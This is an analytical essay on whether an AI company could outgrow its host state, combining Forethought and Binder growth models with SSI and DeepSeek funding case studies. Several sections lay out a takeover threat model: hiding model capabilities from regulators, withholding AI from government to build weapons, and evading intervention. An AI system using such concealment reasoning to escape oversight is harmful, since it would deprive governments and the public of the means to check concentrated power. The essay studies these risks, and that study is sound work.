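# Conflicts among the conditions for an AI company to outgrow its state

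## What the scenario assumes, and how its conditions can conflict

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and several of them openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Some writers think that one such company could become more powerful than its host state, the country whose law, territory and government it depends on. They usually expect this to happen through a feedback loop in which the company uses its models to do AI research, the research yields better models, and those models do the research faster. A company that starts this loop a few months before its rivals might end up far ahead of them, and perhaps ahead of its government.

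The scenario assumes that the company stays ahead of its competitors, covers its costs, obtains chips and electricity, and builds factories, all without the state stopping it. Most versions also assume that it keeps its best systems to itself. Each assumption is arguable on its own. Whether one company could meet all these conditions together is a separate question, because some of what helps it meet one makes another harder to meet.

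### What it would mean to outgrow a state

"Outgrow" in this sense comes from Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which deals mainly with countries but briefly sketches a company that comes to produce more than half of world output. Outgrowing a single host state requires less. A company has done so when the state can no longer compel it, which could happen because of the company's economic size, physical industry or coercive capability.

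Companies are still far from matching the largest states in economic size. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. Other comparisons make companies look larger. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, note that Google, Amazon and OpenAI have valuations exceeding the gross domestic product of many small countries, but a valuation reflects a firm's expected profits over all future years, while gross domestic product measures one year's production. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares more than $109 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2024 with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year.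 Those figures compare sources of AI funding but don't measure whether companies could overrule the government.

Wealth does not put a company beyond the law, since courts and police can reach its bank accounts, staff and servers. Hadshar instead describes a political path from money to power. If AI companies supplied the vast majority of government revenue, governments would lose their economic reason to look after ordinary citizens and would mostly cater to the companies. This path requires enormous income that the tax authorities can see, and it does not depend on secrecy.

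Outgrowing the state in physical industry is harder. A company with its own power stations, chip plants and robot factories would be hard to pressure through its suppliers, but it would still be on some state's territory. Forethought calls the acquisition of physical capital "a big lift" and adds that a government would have very strong national security reasons to intervene, because a company could convert industrial might into military power. In this sense, outgrowing the state depends mostly on automated labour and on the state not intervening.

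A company with coercive capability could challenge the monopoly over the legitimate use of force, which Max Weber took to be the core of statehood. Singh and Reuel recall that by the 19th century the British East India Company had a private army and a governance structure, and collected taxes. It used those powers in India and not over Britain, however, which makes it a weaker precedent. An AI company might need neither great wealth nor much industry to threaten its host state. Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations*, a blog essay, describes two ways this might happen if AI progress is very fast. The police and the military might come to rely entirely on the leading company's AI for protection, even though it obeyed the company and not the ordinary chain of command. Or the company might withhold its best AI from everyone, including the government, and use it to develop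 weapons that could threaten the US military. The first route needs the state as a customer, while the second needs the state kept away so that the weapons can be built unobserved, so even within this one meaning the two routes make opposite demands on concealment.

### The assumed conditions

Put together, the different versions of the scenario draw on six conditions.

- A lead over rivals. Planned Obsolescence puts the top few companies within months of one another, so the feedback loop has to stretch a gap of months into a large gap in capability.
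- Concealment, from rivals so that they cannot copy, and from the state so that it does not act in time.
- Income, enough to keep the chips running and the staff paid.
- Outside compute and capital. Compute here means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models, and a company that builds ahead of its earnings has to do so with other people's money.
- Automated labour together with its physical plant, because AI that thinks still needs machines to make things.
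- No effective intervention by the host state.

Not every version of the scenario uses all six conditions. In Forethought's version, for instance, the company attracts investment by giving far better demonstrations than anyone else, so it is not hiding what it can do.

The last condition is broad, because a state has many means at hand. Singh and Reuel list antitrust suits, fines, export controls, limits on access to semiconductors, compulsory third-party safety evaluations, and control of the electricity grid, which AI companies depend on heavily. They cite an International Energy Agency projection that data centres worldwide will use around 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, more than double the present level. States have also shown some willingness to act. Segal writes that after a dispute in late 2025 and early 2026 over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the AI company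 Anthropic a supply chain risk, even as the US military was using the company's Claude model to support operations in Iran. The episode is evidence for both sides, because the government was ready to punish a leading AI company but was already using its product.

Singh and Reuel also object to treating states and AI companies simply as adversaries. Governments subsidise domestic AI firms, shield them from antitrust action and give them priority for chips and energy. A company that grows with this kind of help needs the state to support it, not merely to leave it alone, and is worse off if that support ends.

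### What the company hides

Writers who speak of a "secret" AI project may mean any of three situations, which run into different conditions.

Under withheld access, the public knows that a model exists but cannot buy it. The company loses the sales of that model but not much else, since investors can still hear about it and officials can still ask questions. In return, rivals find it harder to copy the model's abilities cheaply through distillation (training one model on another's outputs), because they have no outputs to train on. This protects the company only partly. Forethought observes that OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, with a graph relating performance to the computing spent on answers, was enough by itself to make similar systems much easier to reproduce.

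Hidden capability goes further, because outsiders do not know how good the company's best model is. This can happen for a while without a deliberate plan to hide it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that outsiders learn little in such a period because internal use, where a company runs its own models for its own research or business, generates none of the user reports, independent research and press coverage that a released model does. Of the scenario's conditions, hidden capability most undermines outside capital. Investors must either pay for something they cannot inspect or learn the secret, and every investor who learns it might pass it on.

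Laws have begun to address hidden capabilities but mostly leave companies free to withhold access. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, explicitly cover internal use and provide for quarterly summaries of it. Kwon and Casper find the coverage thin because neither law defines how "extensively" a company must use a model before the duty applies, and companies submit confidential risk summaries without the underlying evaluation data or independent checks. The European Union's AI Act also appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, except those developed solely for scientific research, but it requires detailed model reports only when a company places a model on the market. Under these rules, a company can still give the state some information while telling its competitors nothing. This complicates the scenario, because secrecy towards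 competitors protects the company's lead, but only secrecy towards the state holds off intervention.

A hidden facility is a site that outsiders do not know exists, or whose owner or purpose they do not know. It conflicts with outside compute, because utilities, chip suppliers and builders all have to deal with the site, and with any large physical plant. However, a company may not need one. Stix and colleagues warn of what others call a software intelligence explosion, rapid self-reinforcing progress from better algorithms without more chips. In their hypothetical case, algorithms now improve so that each year the same performance takes about a third of the compute, a threefold gain, and automated researchers raise that to a ninefold gain. Because nine is three squared, a year's progress at the old rate would then take six months on unchanged hardware. Anyone watching the data centre would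 see the same building drawing much the same power. The ninefold figure is an assumption, and the company would still have had to finance and build a large cluster beforehand, probably in plain view. But the argument does show how a company could hide what a model can do without hiding where it runs.

### Which conditions collide, and how badly

Three pairs of conditions seem likely to conflict. Secrecy is hard to combine with revenue, because customers will not pay for a model they cannot use, and rivals can learn from a model once customers have access to it. Rapid scaling makes independence difficult, because a company that grows faster than its earnings allow must rely on lenders, chip makers and power suppliers. Automated labour is hard to hide, because robots and factories take up land, materials and electricity.

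How much a conflict matters depends on its type. Some conditions contradict each other. For example, a company cannot sell a model to the public and also keep its existence secret from the public. Strict contradictions are rarer than they seem, and they often disappear when the conditions are worded more carefully. A company can have revenue and still hide its best model if customers buy an older one. Legislation could also create new contradictions. Planned Obsolescence proposes requiring companies to offer for sale any model they use internally, with a third party verifying compliance. Under such a rule, a company could not lawfully use a model internally while withholding access to it.

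Other conditions can hold together, but meeting one makes another harder to meet. This is mostly true of secrecy and revenue, since a company that keeps its AI to itself gives up income from selling it. The main question is how much it would give up. Stix and colleagues think licence income may come to look small beside the value of internal use once a company can expand from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. If they are right, a leader gives up less and less by not selling. Their argument has a gap, though, because a company cannot pay its electricity bill with faster research until it turns that research into a product, a trading profit or a reason for someone to invest, and each of these reveals something about the research.

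Scaling can also conflict with independence, because a company that relies on others to grow gives up some control. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that, other things equal, a leading AGI project will be more powerful the less its intelligence explosion relies on third parties. By that reasoning, a company that rents its data centres and borrows its capital can still lead, but it will have less bargaining power with anyone who can call in its loans or cut off its supplies. Stix and colleagues suggest a bargain in which companies tell governments about their internally used systems and receive access to energy and better security in return. A company that accepted would give up some concealment in order to scale faster.

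Some conditions conflict only if they must hold at the same time. Automated labour and invisibility may be one such pair, since a company could keep its software progress secret for a year and then build factories openly. It could also raise money through public demonstrations and then stop showing its models to anyone. Sequencing has limits, because rivals remember what they learned from a product and a finished factory is hard to hide. A government is also most likely to notice when the company moves from one phase to the next. If the company builds the factories before it can resist pressure, the state can still use the grid, the courts and export rules against it.

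### How the conflicts change the odds

Estimating the scenario's probability requires combining the probabilities of its conditions. The simplest way is to multiply them, which assumes that the conditions are independent. Suppose, using purely illustrative values, that over the same two years the company has a 0.6 probability of hiding its best model's capability (A) and a 0.6 probability of raising enough outside capital (B). If A and B are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true doesn't change the probability of the other, the probability of both is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

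Without independence the answer can lie anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. Imagine 100 equally likely futures, with A true in 60 and B true in 60. The overlap is largest if they are the same 60 futures, which gives 0.6. It is smallest if B is true in all 40 futures where A is false, but that accounts for only 40 of B's 60, and the other 20 have to fall where A is true. For any two conditions with probabilities p and q, the bounds are

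max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(p, q).

The lower bound holds because the chance that at least one of the two happens, p + q − P(A and B), cannot exceed 1. The upper bound holds because the chance that both happen cannot exceed the chance of the less likely one.

If conditions A and B conflict, the probability that both hold is below 0.36. At the lowest possible value, the chance of B given A falls from 0.6 to one third. If A and B could not both hold, their probabilities could not add up to more than 1, so a person who gives each of them 0.6 has ruled out a strict contradiction, perhaps without noticing.

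Some conditions make each other more likely, so multiplying their separate probabilities underestimates the chance that they all hold. Hadshar argues that the more AI development happens in secret, the harder it is for most people to oppose steps towards concentrated power. If so, concealment and the absence of intervention tend to occur together. Six conditions with a probability of 0.6 each would have about a 0.05 chance of all holding if they were independent, but the chance could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6, depending on how the conditions conflict with or support each other.

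The chance of meeting both conditions also depends on the dates attached to them. Suppose A means that the company hides its capability at some time in the next ten years, and B means that it raises the capital at some time in the same period. The chance of both could then be as high as 0.6 even if the company never does the two in the same month. That estimate would not measure the chance of success for a plan that requires the company to keep hiding its capability while it raises the capital.

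## A 2025 model of one company outgrowing the world

In a Forethought essay written in August 2025, the researcher Tom Davidson uses simple calculations to consider whether a country, and then a single company, could come to dominate the world economy just by growing faster than everyone else, without attacking anyone. He describes the essay as speculative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. Still, changing the inputs to his calculations shows how fully each condition would have to be met for the scenario to happen.

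### How a lead in output could widen

In recent history economies have grown roughly exponentially, with output doubling about every 30 years. Economies that grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative sizes, so if the US economy is eight times as large as the British one, it will still be eight times as large in a century. Forethought expects this to change once machines can do both cognitive and physical work. Economies today cannot turn their output into more workers, but after AGI they could do so by building chips and robots, which would produce the output needed to build more. The growth rate would then rise over time, a pattern called superexponential growth. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth by much.

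His illustration uses a hyperbolic curve:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant that sets the pace. Differentiating gives dY/dt = kY², so the growth rate, (dY/dt)/Y, equals kY. An economy twice as large therefore grows twice as fast in percentage terms, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

Suppose a leader starts with an output of 2 and initially grows at 5% a year, while a laggard starts with 1 and initially grows at 2.5% (k is 0.025 for both). After 10 years their outputs are 4 and 1.3. After 15 years they are 8 and 1.6, and after 19 years they are 40 and 1.9. The laggard stays exactly 20 years behind on the same path, but the difference in output becomes far larger. In year 20 the formula gives the leader infinite output, which no real economy can have, so the curve can only describe a limited period before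 growth meets physical limits.

The argument also works in less extreme cases. In a footnote, Forethought considers a leader whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's, which is a 14-year lead at today's growth rate of 3%. If growth speeds up until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead becomes seven doublings. The leader's economy is then 128 times as large as its rival's and makes up more than 99% of the two combined.

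### Trade and supply chains

The formula assumes that each country grows only out of its own output. Because countries trade, the relevant comparison is between trading blocs. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries would outgrow it if they traded among themselves. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

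Forethought thinks a leader in AI might come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The ratio of US output to everyone else's is now about 1 to 3, and an eightfold rise would make it 8 to 3, or 72% of the total. The same calculation gives China two thirds. The comparison is loose, because the calculation multiplies a country's output by eight, while the British figure is for a share of world output. The US share is already about a quarter, so it could not rise eightfold. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so they would not need an eightfold rise.

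Hadshar notes that no company earns even 1% of world output, so the advantage of size behind the argument for countries works against a company. A company would need some other advantage large enough to make up for this.

Self-sufficiency would also be difficult, because no country can make advanced chips alone. The United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch firm ASML knows about chip-making machines before it could produce more of them. Forethought replies that a country with more than half of world output could absorb the lost output. If a sudden break in trade cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would still have more than half of what remained. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate better terms. Once its output doubled every year or faster, it would soon recover from even a large loss. This reply assumes the leader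 has a whole economy to fall back on, which a company at the beginning of its growth does not.

### Whether others could copy fast enough

Davidson finds the most convincing objection to his argument to be technological diffusion, the spread of technology from those who develop it to those who copy it. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods in the 20th century, partly because they could adopt existing technology. Forethought gives a recent example from AI, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose developers copied and improved on training techniques from US companies. Foreign developers can distil any model they can buy access to. They can also take apart any chip or robot they can obtain, and according to the essay, it is unrealistic to keep every copy out of their hands.

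Trade would spread the technology even if nobody stole anything. AI needs people, machines and raw materials to act on the world, and most of these are outside the United States. In one of Davidson's examples, American AI systems tell German workers how to build robots using machines their factories already have. If several AI companies compete for the business, the German firms may keep most of the gains. Either way, the robots are in Germany and build the next generation there.

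A government could forbid such sales, but they are profitable for both firms. The rest of the world learns something from each sale about how to make the technology, which reduces the leading country's future share of output, and neither firm has to compensate the country for that loss. Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to block diffusion. It thinks the most likely case is that the United States and its allies extend their export controls on AI chips, and it also discusses a small group seizing power and then controlling trade.

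Diffusion would matter less if AI sped up invention but not copying. Engineers who buy a foreign machine, work out how it was made and set up their own production line may need a year. If AI makes the leader's technology advance 100 times faster and copying still takes a year, the copied machine will be 100 years out of date when finished, measured by the old pace of progress. Leaks would also become rarer, because few people would know anything worth leaking once AI systems did the research.

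But the copiers would also have AI. They start with a working example, which gives them clues the inventor lacked, and it is not obvious why AI should speed up copying less than invention. Faster trade would also bring them the products sooner. The outcome then depends largely on how far their AI trails the leader's. During a software intelligence explosion, systems six months apart could differ greatly in ability, and the weaker one might copy too slowly to matter. But software progress has to level off eventually, and the followers' AI would then catch up. If physical industry takes several more years to grow, they would have time to copy the machines too, but not if most of that growth happens while the gap in AI is still wide.

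Forethought adds a second route to dominance for countries, which is to seize unclaimed resources. The most valuable of these are in space, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of these resources, which would not raise its share. But claiming them could make a temporary lead permanent, since otherwise the followers would catch up once the leader's technology reached its limits.

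### From a country to a company

In the appendix on companies, the first step is a monopoly on frontier AI. One company automates AI research before its rivals and gets a burst of progress in its algorithms. It then tries to make this lead last by buying the vast majority of AI compute. Forethought suggests it might manage this because its demonstrations could be so much better than anyone else's that investors give it the money, or because its algorithms could get more out of each chip, making chips worth more to it than to other buyers. It might also lobby for regulation that favours it, or sabotage its rivals with cyber attacks. Meanwhile it would fight antitrust cases in court and try to make the government depend on its services.

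Assuming that AI labour will eventually dwarf human labour, a company with such a monopoly would control nearly all the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality. This advantage has to make up for the company's small size. Davidson also thinks the spread of technology would be less of a problem for a company than for a country. Firms within a country compete to sell abroad and so spread its technology, whereas a single company can decide centrally which trades to make and refuse those that help others catch up.

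Cognitive labour alone does not produce more than half of world output, so the second step is to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital. The company has to do this before another company automates AI research and obtains a similar number of chips. Davidson estimates the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. Forethought gets this figure by multiplying world output of roughly $100 trillion by an assumed capital-to-output ratio of four. The company could not buy half of that capital in time, because it would take two centuries at $1 trillion a year, which is more than the US government spends on physical capital. It would have to build machines and factories that build more machines and factories, and do so very quickly.

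### The doubling calculation

Davidson assumes, generously by his own account, that the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months to grow it. If the stock doubles every month, it reaches

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion,

compared with about $400 trillion for everyone else, which gives the company 56% of the total. More generally, if a stock K0 doubles every d months, the time T it needs to reach a target K is

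T = d × log₂(K / K0).

Growing from $1 trillion to $400 trillion takes about 8.6 doublings. That takes 8.6 months if capital doubles every month, 2.2 years if it doubles every three months, and 8.6 years if it doubles every year. Over Davidson's nine months, a company whose capital doubled every three months would end with $8 trillion, or 2% of what the others hold. If its capital doubled every year, it would end with about $1.7 trillion.

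A company that only has to outgrow its host state has a smaller target. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026) put the country's fixed assets at $95.7 trillion at the end of 2025. Of this, $76.7 trillion was structures, $11.3 trillion was equipment and $7.7 trillion was intellectual property such as software and research. Davidson's figures are consistent with this total, since a quarter of $400 trillion is $100 trillion.

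| Target | Size | Doublings from $1 trillion | Time at one month per doubling | Time at three months | Time at one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the world, all productive capital | $400 trillion | 8.6 | 8.6 months | 2.2 years | 8.6 years |
| United States, all fixed assets | $95.7 trillion | 6.6 | 6.6 months | 1.6 years | 6.6 years |
| United States, equipment only | $11.3 trillion | 3.5 | 3.5 months | 10.5 months | 3.5 years |

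The United States, the company's host state, has less than a quarter of the world's capital, but matching it takes only about two fewer doublings than matching the world. The doubling time matters far more than the choice of target. To match the United States within nine months, the company's capital would have to double about every six weeks, compared with about every month to match the world.

The right row for a host state depends on what the capital is for. The total includes $33.5 trillion owned by households and non-profit organisations, much of it housing, which would not help the state in a contest over industry. Equipment is closer to what a factory economy needs, although factories also need buildings and power lines. The figures are also in current prices. According to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Changes in Net Stock of Produced Assets* (2025), the same total rose from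 $68.2 trillion in 2020 to $86.4 trillion in 2022. Higher prices must account for much of that 27% increase.

Matching its host state's capital would not by itself put the company beyond the state's control, because the state also has armed forces. The US economy is vastly larger than North Korea's, but the United States still cannot dictate to North Korea's government, which has nuclear weapons. Matching the state's capital is also not strictly necessary if the government already depends on the company's AI.

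The calculation holds everyone else's capital fixed, which is reasonable over nine months but not over nine years. If the company's capital doubles every year and the rest of the world's doubles every two years, catching up takes 17 years instead of 8.6. If both double every year, the company never catches up. The monopoly therefore has to last for the whole period of growth, because once others have similar AI and far more capital, they can build machines at least as fast as the company can.

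The company would have an easier task if its doublings sped up. If each one takes a fifth less time than the last, nine doublings fit into nine months even when the first takes about two months, although the ninth then has to take less than 11 days. Under a strict application of the hyperbolic formula, the first doubling could take four and a half months, but the ninth would have to take about 13 hours. The task would be harder with a less generous start. If the company began with $250 billion and had six months, it would need 10.6 doublings, or one every 17 days.

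### How fast machines could build machines

Forethought reports Davidson's estimate that immediately after AGI, physical capital would double in about a year, rather than monthly. At that rate, the table gives 8.6 years for the company to overtake the world and 6.6 to match the United States. A monopoly lasting months or a few years would end before the company did either.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar figure by a different method. He used the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the equipment and buildings each industry holds. He added robots and chips to the goods the economy produces, so that it could make its own workers. He then used a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could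 grow. Output doubled roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction delays. If people consumed half the output and the economy reinvested only the other half, output doubled every 20 months.

The result depends heavily on what the economy makes. If capital is worth four years of output, as Davidson assumes for the world, reinvesting all output adds about 25% to capital in the first year, and doubling it takes about three years even if nothing wears out. Binder's economy grows faster because it makes machinery, materials, energy and factories, but few consumer goods. A company could choose the same mix, which is one reason the totals in the table may understate its industrial position.

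Binder considers his estimate conservative in some respects, because it assumes no new technology or superintelligence and uses production methods designed around human workers. But it ignores the rising cost of raw materials as deposits run down, and it assumes the economy is already automated. When he modelled the transition from today's economy, total production took several years to double, because the economy starts with few robots and the machine tools needed to make more are scarce. Electricity generation took about four years to double and another two to double again. Electricity supply would therefore hold back a company trying to grow 400-fold in less than a year, unless it found a much quicker way to build power stations.

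Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is, according to a note introducing a forum copy of *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with him. The same limit applies to his figure as used here. An economy that could double in a year under the best mix of investment might grow more slowly under the mix that owners and regulators choose.

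Soon after publishing the essay, Davidson added a note that makes the company's prospects look better. He had measured the doubling time from the arrival of AGI, but Forethought now thinks the right starting point is the capability that exists just after a software intelligence explosion. The company would keep its lead in AI after its rivals reached AGI, because its own systems would be far better by then, and would lose it when the explosion levelled off and the rivals caught up. Until then, the company would have more capable AI designing its machines and more time to experiment with robots. Davidson now thinks it is more plausible that capital would double fast enough, though he does not give a new doubling time.

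He concludes that a company could plausibly outgrow the world, but that this is unlikely. The company would need a strong monopoly on frontier AI, physical technology that replicates itself very quickly, and a government that does not intervene.

### Where the steps pull apart

In Davidson's account, the company's path to monopoly begins with superior demonstrations, which attract the investment it needs to buy compute. These demonstrations also reveal its capability to rivals. Davidson cites OpenAI's o1 announcement as an example of diffusion, and it shows how much a demonstration can give away. The company could show its systems only to a few large investors, but if it bought most of the world's AI chips, every chip maker and rival buyer would still learn that it expected to use them. The other reason he gives, that the company makes better use of each chip, is easier to combine with secrecy,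 although the company would still have to raise money for the chips. Lobbying brings the company into contact with officials it may want to keep uninformed, and sabotage gives them grounds to prosecute it.

The first $1 trillion of physical capital also has to come from other firms. That would equal nearly 9% of all the equipment in the United States, so sellers would know the order was unusual. Binder expects a general rush into robotics after AGI, with investors outbidding everyone else for machinery and construction workers and raising the prices of physical goods at first. The company's $1 trillion would then buy less than it does today, unless secrecy about AGI had delayed the rush. A chip-equipment maker such as ASML could also demand a large share of the profits, or wait a few months for the company's rivals to catch up and sell to them. The company could try to replace such suppliers,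 but rebuilding their expertise would use up months of its lead. If it gives them access to its AI in return for their products, it helps spread the technology it is trying to keep to itself.

This dependence is greatest early on, before the company can make its own inputs. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast by Forethought, divides industrial growth into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then autonomous machines replicate themselves, and finally manufacturing works at the scale of atoms. In the first phase, the company would have to employ or contract large numbers of people, who would see what they were building. Until the second phase, it could not rely solely on machines it controlled.

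Each doubling gives the state more reason to act, and it can still act until the company has outgrown it. At one doubling a month, the company would pass the federal government's own fixed assets of $4.9 trillion between the second and third months and the US total late in the seventh. A government that took half a year to recognise the danger and prepare a response might have only weeks left to use it. At one doubling a year, the same growth would take more than six years, with at least one presidential election in that time. Very fast replication would therefore help the company beat its rivals and also leave the state less time to respond. But physical growth at that speed would be hard to miss. In the sixth month alone, the company would add $32 trillion of capital, nearly three times the value of all the equipment now in the United States.

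Governments have long had a national security reason to watch industrial growth. War planners originally funded the kind of tables Binder uses, because they wanted to know how quickly industry could switch to making arms. A government could also act before any factories appeared. Binder mentions that the US government temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of the model's hacking abilities.

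If 51% of an economy can outgrow the other 49%, a majority within the winning group could later outgrow its partners, and fear of this might keep the group from forming. Davidson replies to this objection that a single country need not worry, since its government could stop part of the economy from splitting off. This reply counts against a company trying to outgrow its host state. The company would be a part of the economy splitting off, and its plan works only if the government fails to stop it.

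## Safe Superintelligence and DeepSeek, two laboratories funded without selling their best AI

Davidson's company pays for its early growth by showing investors better AI than anyone else has. A company that wants to hide its best model needs another source of money, and two existing laboratories offer possible examples. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), an American start-up, has raised billions of dollars from investors without selling anything or giving a public demonstration. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, ran for its first three years on the profits of a trading fund. Both examples suggest how a company might pay for secret research. They don't show whether such a company could lead the field, because there is no public evidence that either laboratory has ever had the world's best AI.

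### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, formerly the chief scientist of OpenAI, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company says on its website that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. Until it has built one, it intends to avoid product cycles and "short-term commercial pressures". Hetzner (2024) pointed out when the company launched that the founders did not make clear how they would cover its costs or earn a return for their investors.

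So far, investors have funded SSI. It raised $1 billion within four months of its launch and was valued at $5 billion in September 2024. It raised about $2 billion more in early 2025, and by April it was valued at $32 billion. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes the company as secretive at the time. It had about 20 employees, whom it discouraged from mentioning SSI on their LinkedIn profiles. Job candidates had to put their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, before entering the office.

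In July 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA invested in SSI, but neither company disclosed the amount. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* cites an anonymous source's estimate of several billion dollars. Akshita Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist for a figure of $5 billion, which would bring SSI's total funding to $8 billion. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) also puts NVIDIA's investment at about $5 billion but gives a total of $7 billion. The $8 billion total fits better with the $3 billion or more that SSI had raised before.

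SSI's early backers seem to have invested mainly because of Sutskever's reputation. NVIDIA, which invested more than all of them combined if the reported figure is right, saw at least some of the company's secret research first. In the joint announcement, NVIDIA (2026) says it entered the partnership after getting "rare access" to that research.

The investment also gave SSI access to NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin computers. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expects to have ten times as much compute within 12 months. SSI had previously used Google's AI chips in Google's cloud, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026), and Google's parent company, Alphabet, is also an investor. Having two suppliers makes SSI less dependent on either one, but Alphabet builds competing AI models, and NVIDIA sells chips to most of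 SSI's other competitors. A supplier knows how much its customer buys and when, but it doesn't automatically learn what the customer is computing.

The tenfold expansion is notable because Sutskever argues that progress now depends more on new ideas than on scale. His laboratory should therefore be the most likely to manage with little compute, but it still needed a large outside investor once it had research it considered "worthy of scaling up".

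SSI's investors have also been a source of leaks. In early August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has a stake in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to release its first model that month. 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, another SSI investor, announced later in August that he had got access to a new model and called it the most important release of the year. Casado didn't name the developer, and the link to SSI is speculation. SSI appears not to have released a model by early December. Globes reports that some investors are thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, and that SSI now has more than 50 employees.

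Sutskever had already become less strict about the original plan. In a November 2025 interview, which StationLM has published as an imperfect machine transcript, he said that there is a big benefit from AI being in public, and that this is a reason not to go quite so directly for superintelligence. If SSI releases a model, it will have gone about two years without a product, well short of the original goal.

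SSI has raised little money compared with the leading companies. Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May. SSI has raised about an eighth as much in total as Anthropic raised in that one round. To match that round at a valuation of $32 billion before the new money, SSI would have to sell 65 / (32 + 65), or 67%, of itself. It could keep control by issuing non-voting shares, but the new shareholders would still own most of any profit.

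More compute also shortens a company's runway, which is how long its cash would cover its bills if its income stopped. SSI has no sales, so its runway is its cash divided by its spending. Suppose, for illustration, that it has $5 billion left and spends $300 million a year, so its money would last almost 17 years. If its spending rose tenfold along with its compute, the money would last 20 months. Newer chips do more work per dollar, so spending should rise less than compute, but a company without revenue still has to choose between expanding quickly and keeping a long runway.

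### DeepSeek and its trading fund

DeepSeek went much longer without outside investors, taking no outside money in its first three years, according to *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. High-Flyer, the quantitative trading fund of DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng, paid for its research and computing. Such a fund uses statistical models to decide what to buy and sell, and like an AI laboratory, it needs programmers, mathematicians and fast computers.

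Paying for AI with a trading fund's profits is more discreet than selling the AI. When a fund buys a share, the seller learns the price and quantity but not the reasoning behind the order. Competitors get no model outputs to use for distillation. The fund's owner can spend the profits on chips and researchers without persuading an investor that the research is promising. Anyone who notices the profits can attribute them to skill or luck, since successful trading funds existed long before large AI models.

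High-Flyer's profits paid for DeepSeek's research, but that is not evidence that DeepSeek's models could have earned those profits. To outgrow its state on trading income, a company would need both to build better models with its profits and to earn more with those models.

A hedge fund's profits allowed DeepSeek to give its models away, though they might equally have allowed it to keep them secret. DeepSeek published V3 and R1, and in April 2026 it released V4, then the largest model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone could download. It also sells access to its models at low prices. V4 Pro costs users about 35 times less than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for each unit of text it produces, according to a calculation in The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*.

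In 2024 Liang said that DeepSeek had no short-term plans to raise money. He changed his mind in 2026, and 虎嗅网 gives two reasons. The first was that staff were leaving. Ten of the nearly 300 people listed as authors of the V4 technical report had already left. Wang Bingxuan, a main author of DeepSeek's first large model, had gone to Tencent, and Guo Daya, a central researcher on R1, had reportedly gone to ByteDance. DeepSeek's employees held share options, but without outside investors those options had no market price, so employees could not easily compare them with a rival's cash offer. DeepSeek's first funding round gave a new pool of staff options a paper value of about 17.5 billion yuan (about $2.5 billion).

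Any company that pays for its own research in private could have this problem. Its best researchers can see what their knowledge is worth to others, and those who leave take much of it with them. The company can pay them in cash instead, but that leaves less to spend on chips.

The second reason was the cost of compute. DeepSeek had begun to build its own computing facilities. The planned data centre in Inner Mongolia would draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and High-Flyer could hardly have paid for facilities of that size alone for long. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* describes computing power as the main priority of the second round.

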